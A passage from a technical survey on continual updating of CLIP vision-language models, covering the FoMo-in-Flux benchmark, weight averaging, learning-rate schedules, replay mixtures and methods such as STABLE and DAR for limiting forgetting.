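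Static tests won't reveal the problem, and scores on them can even rise because of it. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) labelled web pages by how quickly their content goes out of date and trained language models only on the "completely evergreen" ones, such as how-to guides and scientific explanations. The models improved on reasoning and coding tests. Combining this filter with others left only 10.3% of the pages. The filter doesn't select pages by age, but it removes most news, and none of the tests covered recent events. Publication dates would make such effects easier to trace, but most text pipelines discard them. *CORTEX* (2026), an exception, extracts each page's publication date and uses it to judge whether the content is still relevant.

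## Making many small updates between large ones

Between yearly updates, a developer may need a CLIP model to learn something narrower, such as the names of plant diseases or the styles of particular painters. Such an update starts from a finished model and uses thousands of image-text pairs instead of hundreds of millions. The finished model already does well on many general tasks, and an update can make it worse at them. Even small losses can add up over dozens of updates.

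*A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (Roth, Udandarao and colleagues, 2024) compares model updates to software versions. A yearly update is a major version, learning a new subject is a minor version, and correcting a single fact is a patch. The paper introduces a benchmark, FoMo-in-Flux ("foundation models in flux"), to test long series of minor updates.

### 63 datasets and a fixed budget

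FoMo-in-Flux combines 63 datasets with about 2.5 million images of 23,000 concepts. The model learns from 41 of them, which include paintings, satellite photos, fungi, traffic signs and microscope images of tissue. The other 22, such as ImageNet and its variants, are used only to test how much general ability the model keeps.

Most of the datasets had class labels but no captions, so Roth and colleagues generated captions, using one model to describe each image and another to merge the description with the class name. Their main experiments started from a ViT-B/16 CLIP model trained on two billion image-text pairs from the web. They shuffled the concepts and divided them into 20 updates of about 88,000 pairs each, with no concept in more than one update. Some runs used 50 or 200 updates.

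Each run has a learning score, averaged over the 41 learned datasets, and a retention score, averaged over the 22 held-out ones. Both use accuracy for classification and Recall@5 for retrieval, which counts a query as correct if the right match is among the top five.

All 20 updates together take about a thirtieth of the compute that Garg and colleagues used for their seven steps on the large TiC-DataComp. Every method gets the same budget, which also counts memory:

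$$\text{cost of a step}=\text{operations}\times\frac{\text{peak memory of the method}}{\text{peak memory of full fine-tuning}}$$

A method that uses less memory can therefore take more training steps:

| Method | Operations per step (trillions) | Relative memory | Steps per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 63.4 | 1.00 | 1,420 |
| LoRA (small added matrices), rank 4 | 54.5 | 0.87 | 1,898 |
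| BitFit (bias terms only) | 43.2 | 0.66 | 3,179 |
| EWC | 6,276 | 1.01 | 14 |

The results for EWC, which penalises changes to important weights, are hard to interpret because the compute budget counts each EWC step as about 99 fine-tuning steps, presumably to cover estimating which weights matter. Garg and colleagues put the extra compute at only 20% in their yearly runs. With 14 steps per update, the model sees about 7,000 pairs, and only a third of them are new.

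### Plain fine-tuning, low-rank methods and penalties

Fine-tuning all the weights raised the learning score by about 9.0 points over the 20 updates and lowered the retention score by about 3.2. Of the single-model methods, it learned the most and forgot the most, and much of the forgetting happened in the first few updates. The model forgot despite replay. By default, a third of each batch came from web data like the original training set and another third from earlier updates.

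Methods that train only the bias terms or the normalization layers kept almost all of the model's general ability but learned very little. LoRA fell in between. Raising the rank of its matrices from 4 to 64 let it learn more, but it lost too much general ability for what it gained, by the standard Roth and colleagues used. They drew a straight line between the starting model and a model trained on all 41 datasets at once, and looked for methods that did better than that line.

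EWC retained a lot and learned little, as expected of any method that trained for only 14 steps. Synaptic Intelligence, a similar penalty that estimates each weight's importance during training, had nearly the same budget as fine-tuning and gave the same results. The benchmark therefore shows that one penalty that takes little extra compute didn't help, but it doesn't test EWC fairly.

Freezing one of the two encoders didn't help either. Freezing the image encoder allowed about nine times as many steps within the budget, but training both encoders still balanced learning and retention better.

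### Three ways to average the weights

Weight averaging did well on both scores. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, $\theta_{t-1}$ the averaged weights after the previous update and $\theta'_t$ the weights after training on the new data. The share of the older weights, $w$, was 0.85, 0.9 or 0.95. Roth and colleagues tested three rules:

| Rule | Training starts from | New model |
|---|---|---|
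| EMA-merge (exponential moving average) | $\theta_{t-1}$ | $\theta_t=w\,\theta_{t-1}+(1-w)\,\theta'_t$ |
| ZeroShot-merge | $\theta_0$ | $\theta_t=w\,\theta_{t-1}+(1-w)\,\theta'_t$ |
| Finetune-merge | $\theta_{t-1}$ | $\theta_t=w\,\theta_0+(1-w)\,\theta'_t$ |

EMA-merge is the same as the patching that Garg and colleagues tried on yearly data. The paper's appendix describes some of the rules differently, so the formulas here follow the main text.

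The rules differ in how they treat old updates. Suppose that $w=0.9$ and that training in update $t$ moves the weights by $\delta_t$. Repeating each rule $T$ times gives

$$\theta_T-\theta_0=\begin{cases}\sum_{t} 0.1\,\delta_t & \text{EMA-merge}\\[2pt] \sum_{t} 0.1\times 0.9^{\,T-t}\,\delta_t & \text{ZeroShot-merge}\\[2pt] \sum_{t} 0.1^{\,T-t+1}\,\delta_t & \text{Finetune-merge}\end{cases}$$

EMA-merge keeps a tenth of every update, however old it is. With ZeroShot-merge, the share of an update that remains halves about every 6.6 updates, so 1.4% of the first update is left after 20. Finetune-merge pulls the model 90% of the way back to its original weights each time, so only 1% of an update remains after the next one and 0.1% after the one following. These figures cover only the size of each change, and the model can still relearn old material through replay.

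EMA-merge and ZeroShot-merge raised the retention score above that of the original model during the first updates and kept a slight gain until the end. They learned less than plain fine-tuning but more than the low-rank methods. A larger $w$ improved retention but reduced learning. EMA-merge still performed well when the researchers split the same data and compute into many more updates, while plain fine-tuning got worse on both scores. With plain fine-tuning, it is therefore better to collect data for a few large updates than to make many tiny ones.

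Averaging looks more useful here than on yearly web data, probably because a finished model has more to preserve than the weak early models in the yearly runs. Replay also helps the model keep what it learned in earlier small updates.

### Lower learning rates for later updates

Roth and colleagues best balanced learning and forgetting with a maximum learning rate of 0.00001. Higher rates caused much more forgetting early on, and lower rates limited learning. They derived the value from the original training, which used a rate of 0.001 and batches of 88,064 pairs. Their updates used batches of 512, and reducing the rate in proportion gives 0.0000058, which they rounded up.

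By default, the rate rises to the same maximum in every update, as it did in the best yearly runs in *TiC-CLIP*. For small updates, lowering the maximum each time worked better. The method imagines one long schedule stretching over all the updates so far and takes the maximum from the point where the new update begins. If all updates are equally long, the cosine version gives update $T$ a maximum of

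$$\eta_T=\frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi(T-1)}{T}\right)$$

The alternative is a reciprocal square-root schedule, which falls more slowly in the long run. With a warm-up lasting a tenth of an update, its maximum is

$$\eta_T=\eta_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{0.1+(T-1)}}$$

As a share of the original maximum, the two formulas give:

| Update | Cosine | Reciprocal square root |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% |
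| 5 | 9.5% | 16% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 7% |

The cosine version retained much more general ability but learned much less, as expected, since the last updates hardly change the model. The square-root version learned nearly as much as updates with a constant maximum and forgot much less. It is therefore a second way to reduce forgetting without extra compute, though the experiments tested it only with plain fine-tuning, not in combination with weight averaging.

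The temperature in the CLIP loss matters at least as much as the learning rate. All the starting models had learned a temperature of 0.01. When Roth and colleagues reset it to 0.1, retention dropped by about 20%, and higher values lowered both scores further. Wang and colleagues saw similar damage at 0.07.

### Larger models and larger budgets

These experiments also include what the yearly ones lack, a comparison of CLIP models of different sizes. After 20 updates with plain fine-tuning, the scores had changed as follows:

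| Model | Weights (millions) | Learning | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 150 | +9.0 | −3.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 428 | +9.4 | +0.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 986 | +10.1 | −1.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | 1,367 | +9.8 | −0.05 |

All three larger models forgot less than ViT-B/16 and learned slightly more. This fits the argument by Marek and colleagues that models forget when they have little spare capacity, but retention didn't improve steadily with size, since ViT-L/14 forgot less than the two models larger than it. According to the paper's summary, size helps even within the same compute budget, but the experiment gave every model the same number of steps, and larger models use more compute per step.

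More compute didn't reliably help a model of fixed size. The researchers varied the compute budget for ViT-B/16 from a quarter of the default to six times the default. With plain fine-tuning, the combined score soon peaked, because the model lost more general ability than it gained in new knowledge. With weight averaging, the score rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the budget.

### Which old data to replay

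Roth and colleagues compared five ways of filling the training batches. The changes in the last column are relative to the equal mixture:

| New data | Earlier updates | Web data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 33% | 33% | Reference |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | Learning −14, retention −2.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | No improvement |
| 48% | 47% | 5% | Learning +2.2, retention −0.3 |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | Best balance of the five |

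Replaying data from earlier updates matters far more than replaying web data. Without the data from earlier updates, the model forgets the subjects it has just learned, and even its general ability declines. Cutting web data from 33% to 5% barely affects retention. A developer who has the released weights but not the original training data can therefore still make small updates, as long as they keep the data from each one.

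The mixture with 90% old data seems to conflict with the results for yearly and monthly updates, where training half on the newest data was a good default. The learning score explains much of the difference. It weights all 41 datasets equally, regardless of when the model learned them, so the last of 20 updates counts for only a small part of the score. For a search engine where most queries concern this month's products, 10% new data would probably be too little.

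The kind of web data also makes some difference. Replacing the default sample from LAION-400M with pairs from DataComp's smallest pool improved retention by up to 2.4 points. All the samples had two million pairs, so the amount of data wasn't the reason. Roth and colleagues suspect that DataComp's greater variety of languages and cultures helped, but they didn't test this.

### The order of the updates

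The order of the concepts affected the model's performance during training, but usually not its final performance. Starting with the rarest concepts gave a final learning score of 55.2 and a retention score of 65.6, while going from easy to hard concepts gave 53.8 and 64.3. Performance changed most smoothly with a random order, because each update then contained a mixture of subjects.

Updates built from whole datasets were worse for general ability, with retention as low as 62.8, compared with 64.4 for random order. One of these sequences orders the datasets by publication date, but a dataset published in 2021 can contain much older photos. The sequence therefore doesn't test how well a model follows changes in the world, which the dated pairs in *TiC-CLIP* were built to measure.

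### Tasks with no subjects in common

Most other studies of small CLIP updates train the model on one narrow task after another, with little or no replay. The model forgets much more in these sequences than in yearly web updates, partly because the data for each task lack the negative examples that would help it retain earlier tasks.

*CTP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) showed this with about a million product pictures and titles from nine industries. The model learned household goods first, followed by furnishings, food, beauty products, clothing and so on. While it trained on electronics, no batch contained a food caption, so nothing stopped the embedding of a phone photo from moving towards the embeddings of biscuit captions.

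For example, in the batch of three from the first section, the nurse photo has a loss of 1.41 because the bicycle caption scores higher than the photo's own caption. Without the bicycle pair, the dog caption is the only wrong answer left, and the loss falls to 0.31. The model still confuses the nurse photo with the bicycle caption as much as before, but training no longer corrects the error.

In the *CTP* experiments, the models showed serious forgetting when matching images with texts. A separate part of the model, which combined both inputs and learned by predicting hidden words, did almost as well as if it had trained on all industries at once. The difference is probably because predicting a hidden word doesn't require captions from other industries in the batch. However, the experiments started with an image encoder trained on ImageNet and a text encoder from a language model, rather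 than with a trained CLIP model.

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose uses a third set of weights, $\theta_c$, to guide training:

$$\theta_c\leftarrow m\,\theta_c+\frac{1-m}{2}\,\theta_{t-1}+\frac{1-m}{2}\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_{t-1}$ are the weights after the previous task, $\theta_t$ the current ones and $m$ a number below 1. This average settles halfway between the old model and the current one, whereas an ordinary moving average would gradually become a copy of the current model. The guidance therefore always depends partly on the earlier tasks. The method also penalises changes in how similar the examples in a batch are to one another, but lets the vectors themselves change.

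### How much a strong model can lose

For a finished CLIP model, the losses extend well beyond the subjects of the updates. Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *STABLE*, trained LoRA matrices on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, ten classes at a time and without replay. They then tested the model on other datasets, including Food101, a set of food photos:

| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Forgetting | Accuracy on Food101 |
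|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | not reported | – | 88.4 |
| Trained on all 100 classes at once | 87.5 | – | 86.4 |
| Ten tasks in sequence, standard optimizer | 56.8 | 44.7 | 58.7 |
| Ten tasks in sequence, STABLE | 81.6 | 9.1 | 88.6 |

Training on the same photos all at once lowered the Food101 score by only 2 points, but training on them in sequence lowered it by almost 30. The narrow data alone therefore does limited damage, and most of the loss comes from learning the classes in separate groups.

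STABLE is an optimizer that limits how far the weights can move from where they were at the end of the previous task, $\theta^\star$. The reasoning is that if each class score changes by at most $C$ for every unit the weights move, then the lead of the correct class over its closest rival can shrink by at most

$$2C\,\lVert\theta-\theta^\star\rVert$$

because the correct score may fall while the rival's rises. A photo with a larger lead than this keeps its correct label. The optimizer adds $2\lambda(\theta-\theta^\star)$ to the gradient, which pulls the weights back. It raises $\lambda$ when the distance exceeds a set limit and lowers it again when the model returns. EWC, by comparison, uses a fixed strength, but a different one for each weight.

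Most of the movement comes shortly after a new task begins, so Li, Coppola and colleagues adjust the pull during training. In a test with 100 tasks of two classes each, an image classifier trained with LoRA and the standard optimizer reached only 0.7% accuracy, close to random guessing, while STABLE reached 73.1%. Resetting the optimizer's running averages before each task didn't prevent the collapse, so the averages left over from the previous task are not the main cause.

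The size of the loss depends heavily on how researchers run the baseline. In *Continual Learning with Vision-Language Models via Semantic-Geometry Preservation*, He, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also trained LoRA matrices on CIFAR-100 in ten steps, but their unprotected version reached 77.0% instead of 56.8%. They used a different optimizer, half as many passes over the data and another way of classifying the photos. A new method can therefore look much better or worse depending on the baseline.

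He and colleagues also found that the damage is concentrated where old and new classes resemble each other. If $P$ is the probability that the model picks the correct old class for a photo over a similar new one, a small change in the difference between the two scores changes $P$ in proportion to $P(1-P)$. That product is 0.25 when $P$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $P$ is 0.99, so the same change in scores shifts $P$ about 25 times as much in the first case.

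They used this to improve on penalties of the Learning without Forgetting kind, which keep the new model's predictions close to the old one's. Before each task, their method picks the new photos that most resemble each old class. It changes the pixels very slightly until the old model places them closer to that class, and applies the penalty to these altered photos. The table compares this with other choices of photos, as changes from training without a penalty:

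| Photos used for the penalty | Accuracy on newly learned classes | Final accuracy on all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 77.0 |
| All new photos | −2.8 | +1.5 |
| New photos that resemble old classes | −1.4 | +3.1 |
| The same photos, slightly altered | −0.5 | +5.8 |
| Real old photos | −0.8 | +7.0 |

This helps explain why Learning without Forgetting did so little in the yearly runs, where the penalty applied to all the new pairs. The altered photos help almost as much as real old data, which would be useful to a developer who has to delete each task's photos. But the method relies on a list of class names, and web captions don't come with one.

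### Retrieval and separate add-ons

A classifier can tolerate small movements of its vectors as long as each photo stays closest to the right class name. In retrieval, thousands of captions may lie close together, and a slight movement can push the wrong one to the top. Dobrzeniecka, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, tested this on seven very different datasets, from Flickr photos and paintings to cartoons and medical scans. The model learned them in sequence, and the scores below are averages over all seven at the end:

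| Method | Text-to-image Recall@1 | Image-to-text Recall@1 | General classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 25.8 | 27.4 | 61.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.2 | 38.7 | 62.3 |
| C-CLIP | 34.3 | 35.9 | 63.5 |
| EWC | 38.4 | 40.2 | not reported |
| DAR | 47.5 | 49.3 | 58.5 |

Plain fine-tuning was a strong baseline. After training on six more datasets, the fine-tuned model still scored 73.5 on text-to-image retrieval for Flickr photos, the first dataset in the sequence, compared with 62.3 for the original model. EWC did slightly better than fine-tuning here, unlike on FoMo-in-Flux, where the budget had allowed it almost no training.

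*C-CLIP* (2025) presented a method for learning image-caption datasets from different fields one after another while keeping the model's general abilities. In this comparison, the method learned less than fine-tuning but had the best general classification score. The researchers who ran the comparison say their version may differ from the original because the original study used private datasets and unpublished code.

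Dobrzeniecka and colleagues propose Dynamic Adapter Routing (DAR), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a separate set of LoRA matrices for each dataset. It also stores each dataset's average image and text vectors. For a new image or text, DAR compares its vector with these averages and uses the closest dataset's matrices, or blends those of the two closest datasets if they are nearly tied. The sets of matrices can't overwrite one another, and about 96 sets take up as much space as one full model.

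The reported scores probably overstate the method's performance slightly, because it chooses the matrices using the vectors of both the picture and its caption, but a person searching for a picture supplies only text. When the method used the text alone to choose, it scored 43.0 and 45.0, still well above fine-tuning. Its lower score on general classification is a more serious disadvantage for a model that serves many purposes.

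### Adapting while the model is in use

A CLIP model can also adapt to unlabelled pictures as people submit them, without captions or a separate training stage. *BayesTTA* (2025) applies this approach, called test-time adaptation, to gradual changes such as shifts in light or season. The method keeps running statistics for each class instead of storing pictures, and uses them both to classify new pictures and to adjust the model's normalization layers. It can help the model recognise familiar classes under new conditions, but it can't teach the model the name of a new product, because it uses no captions.

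When the next large update arrives, developers who have been making small updates could continue training from the specialised model, or return to the last general model and add the saved pairs to the new year's data. Roth and colleagues tested only small updates, and Garg and colleagues only large ones, so neither study shows which choice causes less forgetting.
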